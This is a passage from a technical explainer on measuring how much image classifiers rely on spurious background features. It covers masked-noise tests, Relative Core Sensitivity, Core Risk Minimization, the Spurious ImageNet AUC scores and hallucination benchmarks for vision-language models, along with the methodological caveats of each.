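$$x_C = x + \sigma\,\big(z \odot (1-\tilde c)\big), \qquad x_S = x + \sigma\,(z \odot \tilde c).$$

Core accuracy is the accuracy on $x_C$, which has noise outside the core, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy on $x_S$, which has noise on the core. Both now use the same images, and the masks hardly overlap.

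Under the repaired measure, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points with noise outside the core and 34.6 with noise on it. A wide ResNet-50 gained 0.3 points with noise outside the core and lost 11.7 with noise on it. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, these ordinary networks do distinguish between the object and its surroundings, although the enlarged core masks may account for part of the difference by letting in more noise.

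The repair also makes the test less specific. The region outside the core includes water, sky, other objects and any part of the animal that none of the core features marked, so a drop can no longer be attributed to a particular spurious feature. A margin of 30 pixels can also include things right beside the object, so a feeder touching a hummingbird's beak would partly count as core. The new measure is better for comparing classifiers, but checking whether a classifier relies on feeders still requires the mask of the feeder feature.

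### Relative Core Sensitivity

Even with good masks, the gap between core and spurious accuracy depends on how well a classifier tolerates noise. Noise barely affects DeiT-B/16, a vision transformer, wherever it is added, so the model's gap has to be small. Its core accuracy was 94.6% and its spurious accuracy was 91.6%, a gap of 3.0 points. ResNet-50 scored 84.5% and 57.6%, a gap of 26.9 points.

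In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) corrected for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible for a classifier with the same general tolerance. They used outlines of whole objects and called the result relative foreground sensitivity. Singla and colleagues apply the same formula to core masks and call the result Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS).

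Write $a_C$ and $a_S$ for core and spurious accuracy and $\bar a$ for their average, which stands for the general tolerance of noise. If $\bar a$ stays fixed, every point added to $a_C$ has to come off $a_S$. The gap can widen in this way only until one of the two reaches its limit:

- If $\bar a$ is at most 0.5, $a_S$ reaches 0 first. Then $a_C = 2\bar a$, and the gap is $2\bar a$.
- If $\bar a$ is at least 0.5, $a_C$ reaches 1 first. Then $a_S = 2\bar a - 1$, and the gap is $2(1-\bar a)$.

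The largest possible gap is the smaller of these two values, so

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

RCS runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means noise does equal damage on and off the core, and a negative value means noise does more damage off the core. DeiT-B/16 gets 0.22 and ResNet-50 gets 0.46, which is about a twofold difference, compared with a ninefold difference in the gaps.

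### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues also used the masks to train classifiers to rely on the core. Ordinary training minimizes the classification error $\ell$ on the images as they are. Core Risk Minimization minimizes the error on images with noise everywhere outside the core mask $c$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z} \Big[ \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \sigma\, z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big) \Big].$$

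If an image has no known core mask, setting $c$ to 1 everywhere turns this back into ordinary training.

Averaging over all possible noise is impractical, so the researchers draw one noise pattern per image. Networks trained only on noisy images became less accurate on clean ones, and leaving the noise out of randomly chosen batches reduced this problem. The researchers also tried a saliency penalty, which acts on the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels:

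$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sal}} = \big\| (1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \big\|^2 .$$

The penalty makes the classifier less sensitive to pixels outside the core.

They trained ResNet-50 networks four times with each method and averaged the results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
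| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Saliency penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

For ordinary training, the gap is 39.90 points and $\bar a$ is 32.07%, so the largest possible gap is 64.14 points and RCS is 39.90 / 64.14, or about 0.62. With both methods, the gap is 54.89 points out of a possible 72.83, which gives about 0.75. (The published 0.759 is slightly higher because it averages the RCS values of the four runs.)

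Core accuracy rose by almost 12 points without lowering clean accuracy. But the test uses the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the gain may come from exposure to noisy backgrounds. The network could even have learned to rely on whichever part of the image is free of noise. This would raise core accuracy and lower spurious accuracy, as in the table, because the network would rely more on the background when the noise is on the object. The saliency penalty involves no noise, and on its own it barely changed RCS. Accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds would be a better test of whether the network still relies on the background.

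*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) compared several training methods of this kind on six ImageNet classes with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Methods that perturb the irrelevant region during training had better RCS than methods that penalize the network's sensitivity to it, and combining the two improved RCS considerably. This agrees with the earlier result but doesn't resolve the doubt about it, because RCS is again measured by adding noise.

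### Forty-two models compared

In 2022, Singla and colleagues computed RCS for 42 pretrained models on 226,946 images. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The two zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest values, 0.14 and 0.12. Clean accuracy predicted core accuracy poorly. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had clean accuracies of 87.2% and 87.6% but core accuracies of 91.2% and 81.9%. EfficientNet-B4 was one of four models that were more accurate with noise outside the core than with no noise, perhaps because the noise hid misleading surroundings.

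The researchers suggest that transformers rely more on spurious features because their design builds in fewer assumptions about images. Their figures support differences in training as an explanation at least as well. Three small transformers with the same architecture scored 0.20, 0.31 and 0.34 after three different kinds of training. DeiT, which was trained on heavily altered images, scored lowest, and the researchers wonder whether such alterations damage core regions and push the network to rely on the surroundings.

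The noise level also affects the results. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested models at seven noise strengths, from 30 to 210 brightness levels, on ten broad classes with outlines drawn by people. Relative foreground sensitivity rose with the noise for transformers but stayed mostly stable for ResNets. At low noise, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets. The 42-model comparison used a single strength of about 64, near the bottom of that range, so its ranking might change under heavier noise.

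RCS also depends on errors that have nothing to do with the noise. When $\bar a$ is above 0.5, the formula is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C},$$

where $e_C = 1 - a_C$ and $e_S = 1 - a_S$ are the error rates under noise. Both include the images that the classifier gets wrong without any noise. These cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so they pull RCS towards zero.

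Counting only the errors that the noise adds changes some of the comparisons. For ResNet-50, noise on the core added 4.5 times as many errors as noise elsewhere (34.6 points against 7.8). For DeiT-B/16, the ratio was 3.7 (4.1 against 1.1). These ratios are much closer than you would expect from the two models' RCS values of 0.46 and 0.22. The CLIP transformers still have low ratios, at 2.3 and 2.4. Convolutional networks still mostly have higher ratios than transformers, but Swin-S, a transformer with an RCS of 0.22, has a ratio of 9.5.

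A high RCS can also mislead. ViT-T/16, a very small transformer, had an RCS of 0.52, higher than ResNet-50's, yet noise outside the core lowered its accuracy by 24 points. Its RCS is high only because noise on the core lowered its accuracy by 49 points. Reports of RCS should therefore include the clean, core and spurious accuracies.

### Robust networks and their surroundings

Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, which is awkward for audits that take their features from an adversarially robust network. The whole decrease came from the two networks trained to resist changes of length up to 3, the same limit used to train the network that supplies the features and masks. For ResNet-50, the decrease may reflect the robust version's additional errors on clean images. In that version, noise on the core added 5.1 times as many errors as noise elsewhere, slightly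 more than the 4.5 times in the ordinary version.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examined the question using 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Half were trained against changes of limited overall length, as in the audits, and half against changes limited separately at each pixel. RCS fell as the permitted length grew, but it did not fall in the same way under the per-pixel limit.

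Their explanation starts from a linear model with weights $w$. An attacker who can change the input by a vector of length at most $\epsilon$ can shift the output by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the length of the weight vector. A model that puts a weight of 1 on one core feature has a weight vector of length 1. If it moves half of that weight to a spurious feature that usually agrees with the core one, the length falls to about 0.71, and the largest possible shift falls in proportion. Training a model to resist this attacker therefore favors the use of spurious features. If the attacker can instead change each input feature by at most $\epsilon$, the largest shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the spurious features are larger in scale than the core ones.

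They also found the effect without adding noise. On images with swapped backgrounds, using a random background instead of one from the same class reduced accuracy by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against changes of length 5. Robust networks of this kind probably rely more on backgrounds, although RCS alone is weak evidence of this. This makes them useful for finding possible spurious features but poor for predicting how much an ordinary classifier depends on those features.

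### Tests on later models

There seem to be no published RCS figures for classifiers from 2025 or 2026, so the 42-model ranking should not be applied to current ones. Researchers still use the masks, but with other measurements. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) takes ImageNet features that most crowd workers judged not to be part of the object and tests a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It divides each image into 49 patches and replaces hidden patches with ImageNet's average colour. The effect of a region $D$ is the change in the class's logit when the region becomes visible beside a set $T$ of other patches:

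$$\Delta_D(T) = v(T \cup D) - v(T).$$

The noise test measures a region's importance only when the rest of the image is intact. Varying $T$ can reveal a region that supports the class in one context and counts against it in another.

Vision transformers can process an image with some of its patches missing, so patches can be removed without replacing them with anything. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of an image's 196 patches in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more per patch than the object. They too found that training strongly affects how much a transformer relies on the object's surroundings,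 even when the architecture stays the same. The method needs a bounding box but no masks from a robust network. However, removing one patch at a time can miss a spurious feature that covers many patches, such as water, because the remaining patches still show it.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and Moayeri (2022) sort each class's images, without altering them, by how strongly the class's spurious features are active, and compare accuracy at the two ends of the list. The same classes tended to have large accuracy gaps across 89 models, which supports using one network's features to look for problems in another.

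Masked noise is still a quick way to test a suspected feature in an audit of a single classifier. The auditor should also add noise to the regions of the class's core features, use several levels of $\sigma$, and average the results over about ten random noise patterns at each level, as Moayeri, Pope and colleagues did. With 65 images, five features, four noise levels and ten patterns, this requires 13,000 predictions, which take a few minutes on one graphics card.

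## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

Adding noise to the water lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on drakes by 41.5 points. This shows that the classifier is sensitive to that region, in the sense that altering it at this noise level turns far more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse on these 65 images. Singla and Feizi also conclude that the model relies mostly on spurious features for this class. That conclusion needs evidence that the noise lowers accuracy by hiding the water rather than by making the picture strange, and that noise on other regions of the same size lowers it less. It also needs evidence that the region contains water and little of the duck, and that the classifier responds to the same thing there as the robust network's neuron that supplied the mask.

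Noise can correct errors as well as cause them. ResNet-50 recognizes only 58.7% of the training images of "titi", a South American monkey. Strong noise on one of the monkey's core regions raised accuracy by 12.3 points, or eight of the 65 images. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when many predictions change, because corrections and new errors cancel out. With 65 images, chance also makes a drop of 20 points uncertain by about 10 points either way.

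The test images also come from ImageNet's training set, so an ordinary classifier has already learned their labels. Singla and colleagues used training images because ImageNet's own test set has only 50 images per class, too few to include enough examples of each spurious feature. Accuracy before noise is added is therefore probably higher than it would be on new photographs. This makes comparisons with zero-shot CLIP uneven, since CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels.

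### Damage from the alteration itself

A classifier may fail on an altered photograph simply because its training data contained nothing like it. Every way of hiding a region carries this risk, and some also leave much of the region's original content in place.

| Alteration | What survives in the region | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or gray fill | Nothing | A flat patch with a sharp edge |
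| Blur | Colours and large shapes | A smooth patch |
| Noise at σ = 0.25 | Nearly everything a person can see | Grain |
| A different natural background | Nothing | New content that may suggest another class |

Singla and Feizi chose noise to avoid unfamiliar black patches, but noise hides some cues poorly. A red tint survives both noise and blur because averaging neighbouring pixels recovers it. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on colour.

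A sham edit repeats the whole procedure but leaves the suspected cue in place, so it can measure how much the alteration itself lowers accuracy. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses sham edits such as replacing one land background with another.

Their results on ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, allow a similar comparison. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the original photographs correctly. Accuracy was 72.8% when the object appeared on another background from its own category, and 58.7% when the background came from a random category. Of the total loss of 17.5 points, about 3.4 came from cutting and pasting, and 14.1 from losing the right kind of background. Accuracy on a neutral background was 60.1%, so using a neutral background instead of one from a random category made little difference here.

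### Larger masks and stronger noise

The size of a drop means little without the noise level. For "bulbul", a songbird, noise on the spurious region lowered accuracy by 27.7 points at $\sigma = 0.25$ and by 84.6 points at $\sigma = 0.40$. Larger masks also let in more noise. For a colour image with three values per pixel, the length of the change is roughly

$$\|\sigma\,(z \odot m)\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{3\sum_{p} m_p^2},$$

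where $p$ runs over the pixels. To give mask $b$ as much noise as mask $a$, an auditor can therefore start from

$$\sigma_b = \sigma_a \sqrt{\frac{\sum_p m_{a,p}^2}{\sum_p m_{b,p}^2}} .$$

The actual length is also worth measuring, because it can differ from the formula's prediction. For one of the drake's core features, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.45 increased the length from 28.9 to 47.7, while the formula predicts 52.0. This is probably because pixel values cannot go beyond black or white.

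In 11 of the 15 classes that Singla and Feizi show in detail, accuracy still dropped more for the spurious feature than for the core feature after they matched the noise. The exceptions are house finch, coucal, jacamar and bulbul, though bulbul is an exception by only a single image. The clearest case is "band aid", because the noise in the two regions had about the same length at the same $\sigma$ (42.6 and 41.2), so matching it did not require concentrating stronger noise on a smaller area. Noise on the core region lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and noise on the spurious region lowered it by 43.1.

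Matching the noise still compares only two hand-picked regions. Moving the same mask to random positions gives a baseline with the same area, shape and strength. With $D(m)$ for the drop under mask $m$, and $m_1, \dots, m_R$ for the moved copies, the part specific to the region is

$$D_{\text{specific}} = D(m) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} D(m_r).$$

If adding noise to a feeder lowers accuracy by 30 points, and applying the same mask elsewhere in the image lowers it by 22 on average, only 8 points of the drop are specific to the feeder. The masks placed elsewhere should avoid both the feeder and the bird, because covering the bird would increase the baseline drop.

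Wang and Lu use a similar control when they replace activations inside a network. They compare the cue's location with five random regions of equal area and with a region next to the cue. The random regions did not reproduce the pattern at the cue's location, and the neighbouring region gave an intermediate result. Nearby regions are therefore a poor baseline, since they can share some of the cue's effect.

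A background such as water may fill so much of the picture that no region of equal area is left for comparison. The auditor can then put the same masks on photographs of the same class that barely activate the feature, so that the noise covers the same places but hides no water.

Since a classifier such as DeiT-B/16 loses little accuracy wherever noise is added, an auditor should also add noise to the whole image to see how large a drop is possible. If this lowers one classifier's accuracy by 3 points and another's by 60, a region where noise lowers accuracy by 2 points may matter a lot to the first and hardly at all to the second. To compare classifiers, an auditor can adjust $\sigma$ for each one until noise on the whole image lowers accuracy by the same amount, say 30 points.

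### What else the mask covers or reveals

Because the masks are coarse, noise meant for the water often falls on part of the duck too. The auditor can remove the object from the mask by using $m \odot (1-o)$, where $o$ is an outline of the object drawn by a person or a segmentation program. If most of the drop remains, noise on the duck's pixels does not explain it.

Cutting a mask along the duck's edge also causes a problem because it preserves the duck's silhouette. The problem is worst with black fill. If an auditor blacks out the duck and the classifier still predicts "drake", the auditor may conclude that the water was enough, when the classifier used the shape of the hole. Leaving a margin around the object, or masking a whole rectangle, hides the silhouette. The 30-pixel margin around Singla and colleagues' core masks should also help hide it.

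An auditor can also test the shapes by applying the drake masks to unrelated photographs and counting how often the classifier predicts "drake". If this happens more often than with masks from other classes, the shapes reveal the class. Leakage is a greater risk when a network trains on masked images, as in Core Risk Minimization, because each class has its own core features and so its own typical masks. The network could learn to recognize the class from the shape of the noise-free area.

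A mask can also miss part of the cue. Wang and Lu studied mask errors on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where 95% of the training images pair a bird with its usual background. They trained a module that rebuilds the network's activations at the background's location as if the original background were absent, then tested it with faulty masks. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 85.4% with correct masks, 80.9% with masks enlarged by 40%, and 70.7% with masks that had holes over 40% of the background. The study tested a correction rather than noise, but it suggests that the uncovered part of a cue can keep much of its influence. A noise test with an incomplete mask would then underestimate the classifier's reliance on the cue.

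### The same region but a different feature

When the mask comes from a robust network's neuron, a drop in another classifier's accuracy shows that both networks are sensitive to the same region, but they may respond to different things in it. For example, the robust network may respond to the overall appearance of open water, while an ordinary classifier uses the fine texture of ripples, which noise quickly destroys. The ordinary classifier would then lose accuracy without having any feature like the robust network's neuron.

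Neuhaus and colleagues' method for carrying a component from one network to another can help to test whether the feature explains the drop. The auditor finds the matching direction in the audited classifier and measures its contribution to the logit before and after the noise is added. If the feature explains the drop, the images that become misclassified should mostly be those where its contribution fell most. Without this check, the auditor can conclude only that the classifier is sensitive to the region where the robust network's water neuron is active.

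Building the mask from the features of the classifier being audited removes the mismatch between networks. Isolating a feature's role still requires suppressing that feature inside the network.

### Cues that stand in for each other

A classifier can rely heavily on an object's surroundings even when noise on any one part of them doesn't change its prediction. In an invented example, the duck adds 1 to the "drake" logit, water and reeds each have a value of 3, and the highest-scoring other class always gets 3.5. One network adds the values for both water and reeds to the "drake" logit. Another adds only the larger of the two, which it can compute with a ReLU because $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. For simplicity, assume that noise hides a cue completely.

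| What the noise hides | Logit if the network adds | Logit if it takes the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 (drake) | 4 (drake) |
| Water | 4 (drake) | 4 (drake) |
| Reeds | 4 (drake) | 4 (drake) |
| Water and reeds | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Duck | 6 (drake) | 3 (wrong) |

Hiding only the water or only the reeds leaves accuracy unchanged in both networks. In the network that adds, the logit still falls by 3 each time, so measuring logits would reveal that it relies on them. In the network that takes the larger value, the logit also stays the same. Testing one region at a time would suggest that this network relies on the duck alone, but it fails when only the duck is visible. Noise reveals the problem only when it hides both cues together.

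Wang and Lu's results on UrbanCars show that accuracy can drop only slightly even when a classifier relies strongly on spurious features. The images contain a car, a background and a second object. In training, the background and the second object each matched the car's class 95% of the time. On test images where both matched, accuracy was 98.3%. Correcting for the background inside the network lowered accuracy to 97.4%, and correcting for the second object lowered it to 97.2%.

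Both cues mattered more than these small drops might suggest. When Wang and Lu divided the test images into eight groups by car, background and object, accuracy on the worst group was 47.7%. It rose to 68.1% after correction for the background, 65.8% after correction for the object, and 80.1% after correction for both in turn. The further gain from correcting both shows that when only one cue was corrected, the other still affected the classifier. The correction module was also trained to keep the right label, which may partly explain why the drops on matching images were small.

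With five features per class, testing every pair adds only ten tests, and one more test can hide all the spurious features at once. A cue such as the feeder may change the prediction only when the object is absent, and detecting this still requires photographs without the object.

### Cues that persist inside the network

The subtitle of Wang and Lu's paper is *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*. This seems to undermine any test that hides part of a picture, but the removal they mean takes place inside the network. They run a classifier on an original image $x$ and on a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$, which gives activations $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ at layer $l$. They then insert the cue-free activations into the original run, but only at the cue's location $M_l$:

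$$\tilde h_l = (1-M_l)\odot h_l^+ + M_l \odot h_l^- .$$

The rest of the network processes this mixture and produces a new logit $z_c^{(l)}$ for the originally predicted class $c$. The withdrawability of the cue at that layer is

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})} .$$

A $W_l$ of 1 means the local replacement has the same effect on the logit as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means it has no effect. Wang and Lu call a cue locked in once $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

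Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. They kept only the image pairs in which removing the cue from the picture lowered the logit by at least 0.5, which was about half of the usable pairs. Depending on the dataset and network, between 86% and 93% of these cues became locked in, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Replacing a wider area delayed the lock-in but did not prevent it. When they replaced the backgrounds in two different ways, the images ranked similarly by lock-in depth, with a correlation of 0.79.

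Masked noise largely avoids this problem because it alters the picture before the network can spread the cue's influence. The definition of $W_l$ even uses removal from the picture as the standard for complete removal. The masks are more of a concern because Singla and Feizi take them from the last grid before pooling, where a cell over the duck may already carry evidence from the water. A water neuron could then be active there, and the noise would land on the duck. To check this, an auditor can add noise to one small square of the picture at a time and record where it most reduces the neuron's activation. The masks come from adversarially robust networks, which Wang and Lu did not test, so it is unknown how often this happens in them.

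The paper's exact figures call for some caution. In ResNet-50, the logit depends linearly on the final grid, so $W_l$ at the last layer is the share of the cue's effect that comes from cells at its own location. If a background is still locked in there, at least 80% of its effect must come from the cells over the bird, which is surprisingly high. The paper also reports two different worst-group accuracies, 93.8% and 85.4%, for the same correction method with correct masks on Waterbirds. Its measure of a cue's remaining influence should be close to 0 when the cue is gone from the picture, but the paper reports 0.36 for Waterbirds and 0.41 for UrbanCars. A cue's influence plausibly spreads as it moves through the network, but the exact rates need replication.

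### Controls to look for in a report

A report that uses masked noise to claim reliance on a spurious feature should include:

- the number of predictions that changed in each direction, and the change in the gap between the class's logit and its strongest rival's
- results at several noise levels and with at least one other alteration, such as blur
- the drop from equally strong noise on random regions of equal area, and from noise on the whole image
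- the share of the mask that lies on the object, and a check that the mask's outline doesn't reveal the class
- tests that hide the suspected features in pairs and all together
- evidence from the audited classifier's own features, if the mask came from another network

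## Testing on real images that show the suspected feature without the object

A more direct test for a harmful spurious feature than masked noise is to find photographs of feeders with no hummingbird and count how many the classifier labels "hummingbird". Masked noise starts from photographs that contain the object, so it can't show what a classifier does when only the suspected feature is present. The feeder photographs are also unaltered, so noise, a black patch or the outline of a mask can't cause a wrong label, and nobody has to outline objects pixel by pixel.

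### Collecting the photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set of this kind, Spurious ImageNet, mostly from OpenImages, a public collection of 9 million photographs. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They chose 100 of the 322 spurious components that they had found with neural PCA, each from a different class.
2. For each component, they kept the photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class. The four were their robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary convolutional networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B).
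3. They sorted these photographs by $\alpha$, the component's contribution to the class's logit in the robust network.
4. Two people looked through the top of the list and marked each photograph "in" (it contains the object), "out" (it shows only the spurious feature) or "trash" (it shows neither clearly). A photograph entered the test set only if both people marked it "out".

The dataset contains 75 photographs per feature, or 7,500 in total. People had to check that the object was absent from each photograph, because "hummingbird" would be the right answer for a feeder with a bird half hidden behind it.

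The search finds images that activate the component, which may respond to more than its name suggests. For "hummingbird", many of the images showed red flowers, partly because OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore added images from Flickr, using searches such as "hummingbird feeder". The result for this class reflects reliance on both feeders and red flowers.

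### Scoring a classifier

An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes, and an empty feeder belongs to none of them, so any label would be wrong. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore compare probabilities instead of counting labels. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives class $k$ for image $x$. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the ImageNet validation images of the class and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ the photographs that show only the spurious feature. The score is the area under the curve (AUC):

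$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[p_k(x_i) > p_k(s_j)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[p_k(x_i) = p_k(s_j)\big]\Big).$$

This is the share of pairs in which the true image of the class gets the higher probability, with ties counting half. Each class has 3,750 pairs, formed from 50 validation images and 75 spurious ones.

Suppose a classifier gives three hummingbird photographs "hummingbird" probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and three photographs of empty feeders 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10. The first bird gets a higher probability than all three feeders, and the other two birds each get a higher probability than two. The bird therefore ranks higher in 7 of the 9 bird-feeder pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. An AUC of 1 means that every bird ranks above every feeder, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and anything below 0.5 means that the feeder usually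 ranks higher. The robust ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.28 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag without a pole than to a real flagpole.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel most or all of the images that lack the object. If the three birds scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the feeders 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the AUC would be 1, but the classifier would label every feeder "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill".

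The score can also be too favourable because some validation images contain the spurious feature. When a hummingbird is photographed at a feeder, both the bird and the feeder can raise the class score, making the image more likely to outscore one of an empty feeder. An auditor should therefore also report the share of photographs of empty feeders that the classifier labels "hummingbird", and compute a second AUC excluding validation images that contain feeders.

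### Results up to 2023

Neuhaus and colleagues average the AUC over the 100 classes. Their published figures cover models available by 2023. In the table, ImageNet-1k is the usual set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is the larger set of about 21,000.

| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
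| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | not measured | 0.931 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the score of both architectures. One likely reason is that "bird feeder", "flag" and "eucalyptus" are separate classes there, so a network learns to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Further training on the 1,000 classes slightly reduced this gain for the ViT-B. Even after that training, the AUC for some classes, including "flagpole", "bakery" and "wing", could be as low as 0.5.

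A spurious feature can also override an object that the classifier was trained to recognize, as with the bees on a hummingbird feeder. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports similar errors on photographs that clearly show an object from one ImageNet class. Another object in the picture, which has no ImageNet class, causes the classifier to predict a class that is absent.

### The effect of choosing images that classifiers get wrong

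Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already mislabeled. The test therefore can't measure how often a classifier would mislabel an ordinary photograph of a feeder, and it is harder for the four classifiers used to select the photographs than for others.

The second effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose five classifiers each label 20% of photographs of empty feeders "hummingbird", and their errors are independent. An auditor keeps only the photographs that at least two of the first four classifiers get wrong. On those photographs, each of the four has an error rate of 54%, while the fifth still has 20%, although all five rely on feeders equally. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the fifth's error rate on the chosen photographs and narrows the gap between it and the other four.

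*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measures how often vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, report seeing an object that is absent. It searches a web collection for images that lack a given object but for which a chosen model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object, so the chosen model is wrong on all of them by construction. Other models were wrong on 11% to 60% of these images on average, depending on the model. In a random sample of the images found for one model, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so the automatic check for the object's absence was good but not perfect.

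ConvNeXt-L's score of 0.803 is hard to interpret because ConvNeXt-B, a smaller model from the same family, was used to help select the photographs. The selection explains less of the low score of robust networks. Singla and Feizi's robust network was not used in the selection and still scored only 0.651, though it may share many errors with the robust network that was used.

Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small test on photographs they collected without using model predictions or $\alpha$. They used ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, canals and buildings without gondolas, and flags without poles. Their robust ResNet-50 labelled 6 of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", 8 of the canal photographs "gondola" and 7 of the flag photographs "flagpole". The errors are therefore common even without this selection, although ten photographs give only a rough rate. The 95% confidence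 interval for 6 out of 10 is about 26% to 88%.

An auditor can avoid the problem by searching for photographs by text alone and keeping every one that two people agree lacks the object. If feeders are so rare that the auditor needs a classifier to find them, that classifier and closely related models should be left out of any comparison. Augustin and colleagues did something similar for their benchmark, DASH-B. They kept images that misled two models, had two people check them, and reported results for four models not used in the search. The best of these, GPT-4o-mini, correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of the images without the object, and the worst for 40.9%.

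### Newer models and a different way of choosing images

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested vision-language models on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet but chose their own images. For each class, a language model proposed up to 32 cues, meaning things that often appear with the object. An object detector then searched for each cue in 5,000 ImageNet photographs from other classes. For each cue, they took the 50 photographs with the strongest detections and the 50 with the weakest, and asked each model in three wordings whether the object was present. They report the cue with the largest difference in answers between the two groups for each class.

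| Model | False "yes" with the cue | False "yes" without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |

For LLaVA, a feeder was again the most influential cue for "bird". Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so newer models have the problem too, although all five models are small compared with the strongest models of late 2026.

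This test did not select images for being misclassified, and its photographs without the cue give a baseline that Spurious ImageNet lacks. But picking the largest of up to 32 differences exaggerates the effect, since some differences arise by chance. An auditor can correct for this by choosing the cue using half of the photographs and measuring the difference on the other half.

### Why the noise test ranks classifiers differently

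In the noise tests by Singla and colleagues, transformers had lower Relative Core Sensitivity on average than convolutional networks, which suggests they rely more on an object's surroundings. On Spurious ImageNet, however, a ViT-B does better than a ConvNeXt-L. The two tests measure different things, so these results need not conflict.

Adding noise to the surroundings tests whether a classifier still recognizes an object when its context is damaged, while photographs without the object test whether the context is enough to produce the class. Two invented classifiers illustrate the difference. The first, from the opening example, adds 3 to the "hummingbird" logit for plumage and 4 for a feeder, and the second adds 2 for each. The highest-scoring other class again gets 2.5, and the noise hides the feeder completely.

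| Photograph | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | 7 (hummingbird) | 4 (hummingbird) |
| Same photograph, noise on the feeder | 3 (hummingbird) | 2 (another class) |
| Empty feeder | 4 (hummingbird) | 2 (another class) |

Both classifiers rely on feeders, but each test reveals this in only one of them. The first classifier passes the noise test but fails on the empty feeder. The second passes the empty-feeder test but fails the noise test, because it needs the feeder to recognize the bird.

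The two scores also differ in scope. Relative Core Sensitivity reflects everything outside the object, across nearly all ImageNet classes, while the mean AUC covers one spurious feature in each of 100 classes, chosen because the feature seemed harmful. A network could therefore depend on backgrounds in general but rarely mistake a feeder for a hummingbird.

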